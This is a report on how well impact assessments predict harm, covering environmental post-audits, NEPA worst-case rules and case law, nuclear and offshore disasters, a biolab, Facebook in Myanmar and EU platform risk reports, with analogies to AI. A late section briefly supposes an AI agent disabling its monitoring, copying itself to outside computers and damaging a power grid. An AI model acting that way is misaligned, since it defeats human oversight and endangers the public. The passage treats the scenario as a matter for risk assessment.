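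Follow-up is neglected partly because most clients do not pay consultants to return and check their predictions. Ann Joyner, a Canadian consultant quoted by Canadian Consulting Engineer, said that her profession uses formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from houses, but seldom goes back to ask whether the residents were affected as predicted. *Getting Ready for an NSIP Commencement*, a presentation on large British infrastructure projects, lists other barriers, including that developers who build only one project gain little from learning to predict impacts better, and that implementation is weak even where follow-up is mandatory. Developers may also fear that monitoring will reveal damage they would have to pay for, and officials may fear that it will embarrass the people who approved the project.

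In *Environmental auditing*, Bailey and Hobbs studied artificial waterways in Western Australia and found encouraging levels of accuracy and compliance, but they couldn't follow up many predictions because monitoring data were missing. Projects with enough records to audit may also be better run than average, in which case the published accuracy rates are higher than they would be across all projects.

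### Safeguards that assessors assume will work

A forecast usually includes the developer's promised safeguards, so it can be no better than the assessors' estimate of how well those safeguards will work. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, examined these estimates in 68 statements, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015, from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. They reviewed documents and did not visit the projects, so their study is not a post-audit. It can show whether assessors justified their conclusions, but not whether those conclusions were wrong.

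In about a fifth of the statements, assessors judged each impact's significance both before and after mitigation. These statements contained 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed a safeguard. After allowing for the safeguards, the assessors reclassified 425 of these impacts (95%) as not significant. None of the 68 statements documented both how effective the safeguards were likely to be and how uncertain that estimate was. Some safeguards also committed the developer to little, with wording such as "where feasible" or "will attempt".

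The safeguards may really have been that good. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the process may also have already screened out the worst projects, which could explain why the median statement found only two significant impacts. But some of the assumptions conflict with published research. Nine statements were for mines at risk of acid drainage, in which exposed rock pollutes water. Studies have found this pollution decades to centuries after a mine closed, even with modern treatment, yet most of the nine statements covered no more than four years after closure. Only one covered a period comparable to those in the research.

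It was also often unclear how assessors decided that an impact was significant. Every statement relied on professional judgement for most or all of these decisions, and 69% did not clearly describe the criteria. Professional judgement may be the best method available when data are scarce, but nobody outside the team can repeat the reasoning or find where it went wrong. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, governments had approved 78% of the projects, rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest.

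The same weakness would be more serious for a dangerous AI model. Suppose a developer rates the risk of misuse as high before safeguards and low after them, because the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. The low rating depends almost entirely on how often the model still refuses when people try to get around its safeguards. If the assessors simply assume that refusals work, the rating is still uncertain, but the uncertainty lies in an assumption that few readers will check.

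Singh and colleagues also found little that would help with emergent risk. Only 4% of the statements explicitly considered whether several projects together might cause more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects. None proposed extra safeguards against cumulative impacts, perhaps because a developer can act only on land it controls.

### Why a good record on noise says little about disasters

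Auditors can check predictions of effects that are common, measurable and quick to appear, such as traffic noise. Canadian Consulting Engineer makes a comparison with weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right. Nobody gets such quick feedback on forecasts of disasters, because years without a disaster reveal little about whether the forecast was right.

Predictions about road collisions can be hard to audit, even though collisions are far more common than catastrophes. In 2015, evaluators of England's major road schemes had too few cases to draw meaningful conclusions about how the schemes affected the number of collisions. They also judged the accuracy of the collision forecasts to be poor.

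An average accuracy score can hide an error in the prediction that matters most. Suppose assessors make 50 predictions about a chemical works, 49 about dust, jobs and lorries and one about the chance of an explosion. If the 49 are right and the last is wrong by a factor of 100, the assessment scores 98%. Morrison-Saunders objected to accuracy scores in general because a set of minor, reversible impacts can produce a high score even when assessors have failed to deal with a single major, irreversible one.

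The audits cannot settle whether assessors predict catastrophes better or worse than they predict ordinary impacts, such as the number of workers on a building site. Nuclear engineers put far more effort into preventing a meltdown than planners put into counting commuters, so errors in ordinary forecasts don't imply even larger errors in catastrophic ones. The audits' lessons about method apply more readily to catastrophic risks, because a vague forecast, an untested safeguard or a lack of monitoring makes an assessment hard to check whatever the hazard.

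### Auditing an AI impact assessment

These audits all concern physical projects, and it is unclear whether anyone has audited the predictions in an AI impact assessment. The nearest equivalent may be research in which people forecast a model's behaviour and score the forecast against real use, but a model's behaviour is only part of its impact on people.

Many answers in an algorithmic impact assessment would be difficult to compare with actual impacts because they are not predictions. If a department states which data its system uses and how applicants can appeal, an auditor can check only whether the statement is true. A benefits office could make a testable prediction by writing that its system will reject no more than 2% of eligible applicants in its first year, with no age group above 3%. It would also have to say how it will find the eligible people it rejected, since many will never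 appeal.

Monitoring could be easier than on a construction site, because software can record every decision at little cost. But the organisation that runs the system usually holds those records, so an outside auditor would need access to them. The system may also change after the assessment, because an AI developer can replace the underlying model several times a year. An auditor would need to know which version produced each result. Otherwise, the auditor could not tell whether a forecast was wrong or the office was no longer using the system it had assessed.

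## How US government reviews handled unlikely disasters

Disasters are too rare for audits to score predictions of them, so most of the evidence on catastrophic risk comes from legal disputes and individual cases. The longest record is from the United States, where officials and judges applying NEPA have argued since the 1970s about what an agency must write when a project might cause terrible harm that nobody can confidently predict.

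### The worst case rule of 1978

Congress created the Council on Environmental Quality, a small body in the White House, to advise the president on NEPA. In 1977 President Carter told it to write rules that would bind every federal agency. Under one of the rules it issued in 1978, an agency that lacked information essential to choosing among alternatives had to get it unless the cost was exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a worst case analysis in its impact statement and indicate how probable the worst case was.

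Yost, who had led the drafting of the rule, explained its purpose in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983). He argued that when an agency wants to do something that could have severe consequences, but does not know what they will be, it must at least look at the worst that might happen "before it plunges ahead". He expected such situations to be rare but important.

The leading case was *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). The Army Corps of Engineers wanted to permit a port for oil supertankers in Galveston Bay, a nursery for most of the fish that Texas's commercial fleet caught. Environmental groups objected that the impact statement did not analyse a worst-case spill. The Corps replied that NEPA did not require it to consider a supertanker losing all its cargo in the bay. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, disagreed and held that the Council had intended exactly this kind of analysis.

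The rule could also stop a project, at least temporarily. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), a law journal note, describes a dispute over herbicides in Oregon's forests. Scientists did not know what level of exposure was safe, and more research could not settle the question. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, barred the government from spraying until it had written a worst case analysis.

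### What replaced it

Agencies and businesses asked the Council to change the rule. In 1983 it proposed guidance that would apply the rule only to harms that met a minimum probability, but withdrew the proposal after commenters warned that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters. It then proposed a new rule and received 184 comments, 81 from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most commenters supported the general approach. The Council published the final version in the Federal Register (1986).

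| Situation | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can obtain essential information without exorbitant cost | Obtain it | Obtain it |
| The agency cannot obtain it | Weigh the need for the project against the possible harm, and analyse the worst case if going ahead | State what is missing and why it matters, summarise the credible evidence, and evaluate the impacts by accepted methods |
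| The harm would be catastrophic but is unlikely | Covered, with no stated threshold | Covered if the analysis has credible scientific support, is not "pure conjecture" and is within the "rule of reason" |
| Probability of the harm | The agency must indicate it | The Council encourages the agency to give it where the data are reliable |

The Council accepted scientific evidence as credible if it was based on any theoretical approach or research method that scientists generally use, and it refused to adopt a narrower definition. It also required agencies to report responsible opposing views that met the same standard. Under the rule of reason, a principle created by judges, agencies should use common sense to decide how much to analyse. The Council quoted a 1973 ruling that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable" but cannot refuse to write an impact statement just because it would have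 to forecast.

It also quoted *Trout Unlimited v. Morton* (1974), in which the Ninth Circuit said that an impact statement need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences". The case concerned the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in June 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time, killing 11 people. The remote consequence at issue was the building of second homes nearby, so the judges had not dismissed a warning about the dam's safety.

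The Ninth Circuit continued to require worst case analyses after 1986. It reasoned that the old rule had only written down what courts already required, so the Council could not remove the requirement by repealing the rule. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Forest Service did not know how a proposed ski resort would affect a large herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that NEPA requires agencies to describe impacts even when they are very uncertain, but does not require a worst case analysis.

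### Arguments over the change

The Council mainly objected that worst case analysis can "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". A critic can always imagine a worse accident, and the 1978 rule set no point at which an agency could stop. The Council also thought that officials should weigh the need for a project against its risks after reading the finished statement, when they know more. It denied that the new rule offered reluctant agencies "an escape route", since they still had to evaluate foreseeable catastrophes.

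The 1989 note argues that agencies pressed for repeal of the old rule because the worst case analyses it required embarrassed them and helped their opponents in court. The evidence for that motive is mostly circumstantial. But one commenter on the 1986 rule made a similar point about the duty to obtain missing information, which the Council kept. The commenter called this duty a deliberately high standard meant to counter the agencies' "demonstrated reluctance to seek out information".

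The note's best example is the *Exxon Valdez*, a supertanker that hit a reef in Alaska in March 1989, five weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. It spilled more than ten million gallons of oil and overwhelmed the containment plans. According to Exxon, tankers had already made about nine thousand successful passages through the sound. If each voyage carries an independent 1-in-9,000 risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 9,000 voyages is about 63%. Whether a disaster counts as improbable therefore depends on whether assessors consider one voyage or the whole trade.

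Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, supported the 1986 rule change but doubted that new wording alone would alter how agencies wrote their statements. That doubt seems justified, because both the old and new rules let the agency that wanted the project judge what was worth analysing. The 1986 rule sensibly limited what agencies had to analyse, but it required them to discuss a harm only if there was some research behind it, so an assessment could omit a hazard that nobody had studied.

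### Multiplying probability by harm

An agency must also decide whether an unlikely harm is significant. Tsuda's *Administrative Bulkheads* (2021) reviewed five decades of rulings and found that courts mostly look at expected impact, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Under this approach, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths.

The method can make an assessment more demanding. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Third Circuit Court of Appeals faulted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for failing to consider accident safeguards separately for each plant. The Limerick reactors were within 25 miles of Philadelphia, so an accident there would do more damage than an equally likely one in the countryside.

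More often, multiplying a catastrophe's harm by its probability makes the risk look negligible. When the Department of Transportation allowed trucks to carry radioactive material through cities, it estimated that a catastrophic urban accident would happen once in 300 million years. A court accepted in 1983 that the risk was insignificant, although the department had left human error and sabotage out of the analysis. Such a low estimate is reliable only if it covers the likely causes of an accident, and these are two of the likelier ones.

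A ruling from July 2026 shows how the method works today. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one general impact statement for all plants that apply to extend their licences. In it, the Commission rates the impact of severe accidents as "small" because, although they could be very damaging, they are extremely unlikely. Two environmental groups argued that the Commission had neglected ageing parts and climate change. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected their challenge in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Commission's new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than an upper bound from 1996 that it had already considered small, and the other factors it examined would raise the risk only four- or fivefold.

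The same court had ruled against the Commission in 2012 over leaks from pools of spent fuel. In that case the Commission had mostly pointed to the mild effects of past leaks and to its own inspection programme. Garcia considered the later case different because the Commission had studied the accidents themselves and used its safety programmes only to support one assumption, that parts would not fail more often as they aged. Similarly, a developer that gives its AI system a low risk rating can use its safeguards to support its analysis of the risk, but listing them does not replace that analysis.

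### Whether deliberate attacks count

A harm can be foreseeable even if it depends on someone committing a crime. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), residents challenged a licence to store spent nuclear fuel at a power plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to assess the effects of a terrorist attack because it considered an attack too remote from its decision and impossible to quantify. The Ninth Circuit rejected both reasons, because the government was spending heavily to protect nuclear plants from such an attack and an agency can analyse an unlikely catastrophe without a precise probability.

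Tsuda notes that the evidence about spending could support either side, because good security also makes a successful attack less likely. The court's answer on quantification is harder to dispute, because agencies would have an incentive not to try to quantify risks if they could ignore the ones they were unable to measure.

Three years later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, where the state wanted the Commission to assess an air attack. The judges borrowed proximate cause from tort law, which holds people liable only for the reasonably direct results of their actions. They reasoned that the terrorists' crime and other government agencies' duty to keep aircraft secure came between the licence and the harm. The court added that the Commission's general impact statement already covered sabotage.

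This view had precedents. In 1984 a court ruled that the government could approve plastic liquor bottles without considering whether a criminal might inject poison through the sides. That seems reasonable, because a poisoner would gain little from the switch to plastic. The argument is weaker when a project would let an attacker cause a catastrophe they could not otherwise cause.

After losing the argument in California, the Commission analyzed an attack and again found no significant impact. The Ninth Circuit upheld the analysis in 2011.

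### The law since 2025

The 1986 rule no longer binds federal agencies. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies. It withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective April 2025, and confirmed the decision in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

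Agencies now write their own procedures. The Council's current guidance, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Scarlett, 2025), offers them an optional template and suggests that they consider voluntarily relying on the old regulations for reviews already under way. An agency can therefore keep the sentence about unlikely catastrophes, but no general regulation requires it to.

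NEPA still requires agencies to discuss "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Congress added that phrase in 2023 but did not specify whether it covers unlikely catastrophes. Congress also relaxed agencies' duty to fill gaps in their information. An agency can now decline research if the cost or delay would be unreasonable, even if the cost is not exorbitant.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on the Utah railway, *Seven County*, makes omissions harder to challenge. Judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how broadly and deeply to look. Even if a statement is deficient, judges need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open how new this is, saying the Court "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps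 announced entirely new standards". The case did not concern deliberate attacks, so the two appeals courts still disagree about those. But an agency that leaves them out probably has a better chance in court than it did in 2006.

*Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, from rebuilding.tech, would go further, counting an effect as significant only if empirical evidence shows it is highly likely to occur. That definition would exclude nearly every catastrophic risk. Tsuda instead wants a rule that presumes an effect is significant if it could spread beyond one locality. He compares it to the bulkheads that stop one breach from flooding a whole ship. Agencies would learn from small local mistakes but face heavier procedures where mistakes could spread.

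Even a strict rule would govern only an agency's analysis, not its decision. *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) observes that nobody has ever won a NEPA challenge to the substance of an agency's decision.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. No commercial plant had suffered a meltdown that could serve as a benchmark. Rasmussen's team published the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. It became the founding work of probabilistic risk assessment, a method researchers have since proposed for AI.

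The team broke each accident into a chain of failures that engineers could estimate separately. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years. But if one fire can burst the pipe and cut power to the pump, the true risk may be far higher.

The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and predicted that most melts would kill few people or none. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 30 years would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of at least one melt. The executive summary made the risk sound less worrying by comparing deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from meteorites.

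The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, criticized the study for underestimating shared causes of failure and human error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor safety, then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

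Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open. Misled by their instruments, the operators did not realise that coolant was escaping, and they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, and a presidential commission expected little or no effect on physical health.

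The study had foreseen the danger fairly well. Although it examined two plants of other designs, it concluded that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe ruptures that most concerned regulators. The presidential commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident of this general kind should have been expected in the roughly 400 reactor-years American plants had already run. The study's estimate for a core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, gives only a 2% chance over the same period. One accident is not enough to tell whether that estimate was wrong or the industry was unlucky.

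The warning had too little influence, and regulators still gave most of their attention to large ruptures. The government also left the most severe accidents out of impact statements because it considered them too improbable, and a court had approved this in 1975 for a plant in North Carolina. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the core was not damaged. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. In 1980, after the accident, the Commission began requiring impact statements to consider core melts.

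### Deepwater Horizon

The *Deepwater Horizon* was a drilling rig that BP leased to explore for oil off Louisiana. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, wrote a broad environmental impact statement in 2007 for several years of lease sales, and a shorter assessment for the sale that included BP's site. When BP submitted its plan for the well in 2009, the agency approved it under a categorical exclusion, NEPA's exemption for types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect.

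In one of its 2007 reviews, the agency assumed that a large spill from a platform would release no more than 1,500 barrels. In another, it gave 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of a large spill and expected the oil to disperse mostly at sea. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed for 87 days. Government scientists estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, more than 1,000 times the second review's figure. A federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the water, about 700 times that figure.

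The 4,600 barrels may have been a good estimate of a typical large spill, since most spills come from ordinary leaks and broken pipelines. But it was the wrong number for planning against a blowout, because the size of a typical spill doesn't show how bad the worst one could be. The agency had evidence of how bad a blowout could be, because in 1979 the Ixtoc I well in the Mexican part of the Gulf had blown out and released more than three million barrels over about nine months. A deepwater blowout would therefore have passed the 1986 test easily, since a blowout had already happened in shallower water and considering one in deep water didn't require conjecture.

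BP had calculated a worst case, as rules on spill response required. Its 2009 plan stated that an uncontrolled blowout could release 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the highest rate scientists later estimated for the real one. BP certified that it could respond to a spill of that size, and the agency accepted the assurance. The company's regional response plan listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live in the Gulf of Mexico.

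This complicates the case for bringing back the 1978 rule. An agency can have an alarming figure on file and still approve a project if it accepts an untested claim that safeguards will cope. The figure would have been more useful if someone had asked BP to show how it would cap a well under 1,500 metres of water. After the disaster, engineers had to invent much of the equipment and test it while the oil flowed. The government's later impact statements for the Gulf did include an analysis of a catastrophic spill.

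### The Kansas animal-disease laboratory

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle and pigs, and an outbreak can immediately close a country's export markets. For decades the United States confined research on the live virus to Plum Island, off the coast of New York. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country, as the site for a replacement called the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. The virus had already escaped from a research site at Pirbright, England, in 2007 and infected nearby farms.

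Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk at the Kansas site and the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the work. The department finished its assessment in 2010. Its figures implied a chance of nearly 70% that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought the true risk could well be higher, because the assessment had missed some routes of escape and lacked evidence that the planned safeguards would work.

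The department replied that the estimate did not reflect safeguards it would add later. Congress required a second assessment and a second review. In 2012 the new assessment put the 50-year probability at 0.11%.

| Estimate | Over 50 years | Equivalent yearly chance | Probability times cost, using the 2010 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 assessment | Nearly 70% | About 1 in 42 | $6 billion to $35 billion |
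| 2012 assessment | 0.11% | About 1 in 45,000 | $10 million to $55 million |

The expected damage was several times the laboratory's eventual cost of about $1.25 billion under the first estimate, but trivial under the second. Some of the drop was real, because the designers had strengthened the building against tornadoes and improved its containment. The second group of reviewers acknowledged these improvements but did not believe the new figure. They found that the assessors had assumed implausibly low rates of human error, underestimated how much virus could escape, and treated failures as independent when one might cause another. They concluded that the new assessment was inadequate for judging the laboratory's risk.

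The government still went ahead, starting work on the main building in 2015 and opening it in May 2023. We will not soon learn from experience which estimate was closer, because even if the higher one were right, there would be a 93% chance of no escape during the first three years of work with the virus.

The reviews improved the design and delayed construction, but they did not change the site, which the department had chosen before the first detailed assessment. They also showed how unstable such estimates can be, since the figure fell by a factor of about 600 in two years. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the judges were reassured by a margin of about 100. The two margins are not equivalent, because the Commission had decades of operating records behind its estimate and the Kansas assessors did not. Still, a large margin protects only against errors that the people making the estimate have thought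 of.

### What made some assessments more useful

The offshore drilling reviews were the least useful of the three. They gave a single figure for a typical spill and did not trace how a blowout might start, continue and overwhelm the response. The reactor and laboratory studies also produced doubtful totals, but they set out each chain of events, so others could find the weak steps. An engineer who distrusted the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure of 1 in 20,000 could still learn from it that small leaks deserved more attention.

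Outside review mattered because the sponsors had reasons to prefer a low risk estimate. Both review groups could examine the calculations, and both found understated uncertainty and dependent failures. The Kansas review was the only one with direct power over the project, because Congress had made funding conditional on it. That power was limited, since the department had to obtain a review but did not have to satisfy the reviewers.

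The way an agency expresses a risk can also determine whether anyone acts on it. The comparison with meteorites encouraged readers to ignore the accidents that the rest of the study described. A plant manager could have acted on a statement that small leaks are the main danger and that operators may misread them.

People remember these three cases because something went wrong or the argument was fierce. A review that led engineers to fix a dangerous valve in time would leave almost no public trace.

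### Applying the 1986 test to an unprecedented AI harm

NEPA does not normally apply when a private company releases an AI model, because no federal agency has to approve the release. But the 1986 wording is still a reasonable test for which unlikely AI catastrophes an assessment should cover.

An AI model might help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. This harm can pass the test even if no such attack has occurred. Researchers can compare what novices achieve with and without the model, which is a generally accepted method. It is harder to decide whether an assessment must cover deaths that depend on a criminal's actions after release. A developer that followed the Third Circuit could leave the attack out as too remote, but one that followed the Ninth would have to include it. The Ninth Circuit's approach suits this case better because the concern is that the model might enable an attack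 that would otherwise have failed.

When an AI agent causes a disaster while pursuing its own task, there may be no criminal whose act breaks the chain of causation, so the problem is evidence. Assessors might worry, for example, that an agent will disable its monitoring, copy itself to outside computers and then damage a power grid. They can test each step in a controlled setting. Any step the agent completes is no longer conjecture, but the whole sequence may still be, because success at separate steps does not establish that an agent would ever combine them. Under the 1986 rule, the assessors would have to explain this gap and report the views of responsible scientists who disagreed with them. They could not drop the scenario merely because they had no estimate of its probability.

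An emergent harm that nobody has described would fail this test. If thousands of agents may interact in unknown ways, assessors have no mechanism to test and no evidence to summarise. The 1978 rule would not have helped much either, since assessors have to name a harm before they can describe its worst case. The most they could do is state that they do not know how the agents will interact and explain why that matters.

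A harm can also fail the evidence test because nobody has looked for it. If a developer never tests whether its agent can copy itself, there may be no credible evidence that it can, and the developer can call the danger conjecture. The 1986 rule limited this problem by also requiring agencies to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant. A developer that adopted the evidence test without this requirement could leave a catastrophe out of its assessment by not running the experiment.

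## Human rights and algorithmic impact assessments in practice

The NEPA cases involved disasters from physical projects that needed government approval. Companies and public bodies now also assess social networks, automated decisions and AI systems, often without needing outside approval. The best-known case is Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook spread quickly in Myanmar from about 2013, when the country opened its telephone market after decades of military rule. By 2018 it had around 20 million users there, roughly the country's entire online population, and for many of them it was the main source of news. In 2016 and 2017 the army drove more than 650,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the western state of Rakhine. A United Nations fact-finding mission later called for military leaders to be prosecuted for genocide, and documented how officials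 and some Buddhist monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya.

Facebook hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, but BSR kept editorial control, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). The assessment ran from May to September 2018, about five years after Facebook use began growing rapidly in the country and the year after the worst violence, so it could not have prevented that violence.

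BSR consulted around 60 people in Myanmar, including activists, charities, start-ups and government representatives, and interviewed Facebook staff. For each risk, it considered how many people might suffer, how badly, and whether a remedy could restore them to the position they were in before. It also judged how likely the harm was in the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it, and how much the company could do about it. BSR considered hate speech and incitement highly likely because both were already happening.

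The most disputed judgement was about Facebook's connection to the harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products. A company that contributes must stop doing so. A company that is only linked must also act, but how depends partly on its influence over the people responsible for the harm. BSR concluded that Facebook was directly linked to threats to people's safety through users who broke its rules, but that it did not cause or contribute to those threats.

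Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, argue that BSR left out the two most important subjects. One was the effect of News Feed, which ranks what each user sees and tends to favour posts that attract reactions. The other was the long history of persecution of the Rohingya, which they think any assessment in Myanmar should have started from. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objects that BSR dealt only cursorily with past atrocities. The UN principles tell companies to "identify and assess" their impacts, whereas BSR had set out to "identify and prioritize" them.

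Both criticisms contain errors. Latonero and Agarwal write that BSR found no contribution to any harm, but BSR did find that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes posts by mistake. They also write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators' finding of genocide, but BSR started work three months before the investigators published their report in August 2018. Opinio Juris claims that BSR ignored the "directly linked" category, which appears throughout BSR's tables.

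The objection about News Feed still holds after these corrections. "Directly linked" is a reasonable description if Facebook only hosted hateful posts, but the company arguably contributed to the harm if its ranking system showed those posts to many more people because they provoked reactions. BSR mentioned that an algorithm ranks the feed and recommended research into how hate speech spreads, but it did not examine the ranking system's effect before reaching its conclusion.

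BSR wrote in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that it focused on the future to avoid repeating what was already well documented about the past. That is a fair reason not to repeat the UN's investigation, but a weaker one for leaving out the ranking system, because outsiders could not study that system without Facebook's help and BSR was in a better position to ask for it.

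BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a human rights policy, carry out similar assessments in other high-risk countries, enforce its rules on violent misinformation more strictly, publish data on Myanmar and prepare for the 2020 election. Warofka (2018) replied for Facebook in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepting that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook had since hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. In the third quarter of 2018 it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63% of which it had found itself, up from 13% in late 2017.

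These changes are hard to attribute to the assessment because several were under way before BSR finished it. The 63% figure also excludes any hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught, so it does not show how much remained.

BSR recognized that Facebook might be blocked but underestimated the likelihood. It thought the government was unlikely to block the site, because officials relied on it themselves, but warned that the army might retaliate if the company acted against military interests. One of several possible futures it listed was an attempt by the army to increase its power. In February 2021 the army seized power and within days ordered internet providers to block Facebook.

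Latonero and Agarwal think that an assessment before Facebook entered the market would have marked Myanmar as a "hot spot". This is plausible, because the persecution of the Rohingya and the lack of a free press were well known. But even if a consultant's report had identified the risk, Facebook might have ignored it. Local groups had been raising concerns with the company since 2012, and some travelled to its California headquarters between 2015 and 2017 to warn staff in person, yet it did not act on those warnings.

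### Yearly risk reports from the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since made a form of assessment compulsory. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users must assess "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. The companies must reduce the risks they find, pay for an outside audit and publish the results. They must also assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on these risks before they deploy it.

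Nineteen of the 25 services then covered by the risk assessment rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) published their first reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that this first round of reports largely failed to consider how a platform's design creates risk, and was vague about data and methods.

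Later rounds were easier to read but not much more informative. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, reviewed three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), it concluded that the reports, each over 100 pages long, still lacked the detail needed to check them. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining how severe or likely the harm was to any particular right. X sorted its risks into three tiers but did not disclose the thresholds between them.

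The companies often supported their claims with figures that could not prove them. X reported that users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and that it overturned 1% of those appeals. It concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate, but this calculation covers only appealed labels and omits harmful posts that X failed to label.

ECNL's use of appeals data also needs care. In the first half of 2025, TikTok reported over 98% accuracy for its automated moderation but restored about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints. ECNL reasonably asks why the risk assessment did not discuss this difference. The figures may be compatible, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong. For instance, if TikTok made 100 million removals with 98% accuracy, two million would be mistakes, which is more than the number of items it restored.

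*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by two other civil society groups, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined how seven services assessed risks to elections and public debate. It found no substantive progress between the reports published in late 2024 and those published a year later. It scored each company from 1 to 5 on four benchmarks, such as whether outsiders could tell if the company's safeguards worked. Meta, Google and LinkedIn scored no higher than 3 on any of them. Most companies blamed "bad actors" for the risks and treated their own recommendation systems as neutral. In Myanmar, BSR had made a similar distinction between bad actors and the platform's own systems.

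These reviewers campaign for stricter rules, and their scores depend on judgement. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, compared the companies' promises with a record of what they did. They first read the election sections of eight platforms' risk reports. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most measures. They then analysed 1.58 billion moderation decisions that the platforms reported to an EU database between March and October 2024, which included the European Parliament elections in June.

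The platforms' reported moderation did not change significantly around the elections. The promised measures may have made little practical difference, or the database may be too crude to show their effects, since platforms fill it in themselves and omit many optional details. Measures such as directing voters to official information would not appear as moderation decisions. The study is still a rare attempt at follow-up, and it shows that even a very large public record may not let outsiders check whether a safeguard worked.

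The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against these companies, has started to challenge the assessments themselves. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had inadequately assessed the "rabbit hole" effect of its main feed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The concern is that the feed learns from what a user watches and may then show one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. This is a simple example of emergent risk, because a reviewer could approve each video and still miss the harm done by the sequence.

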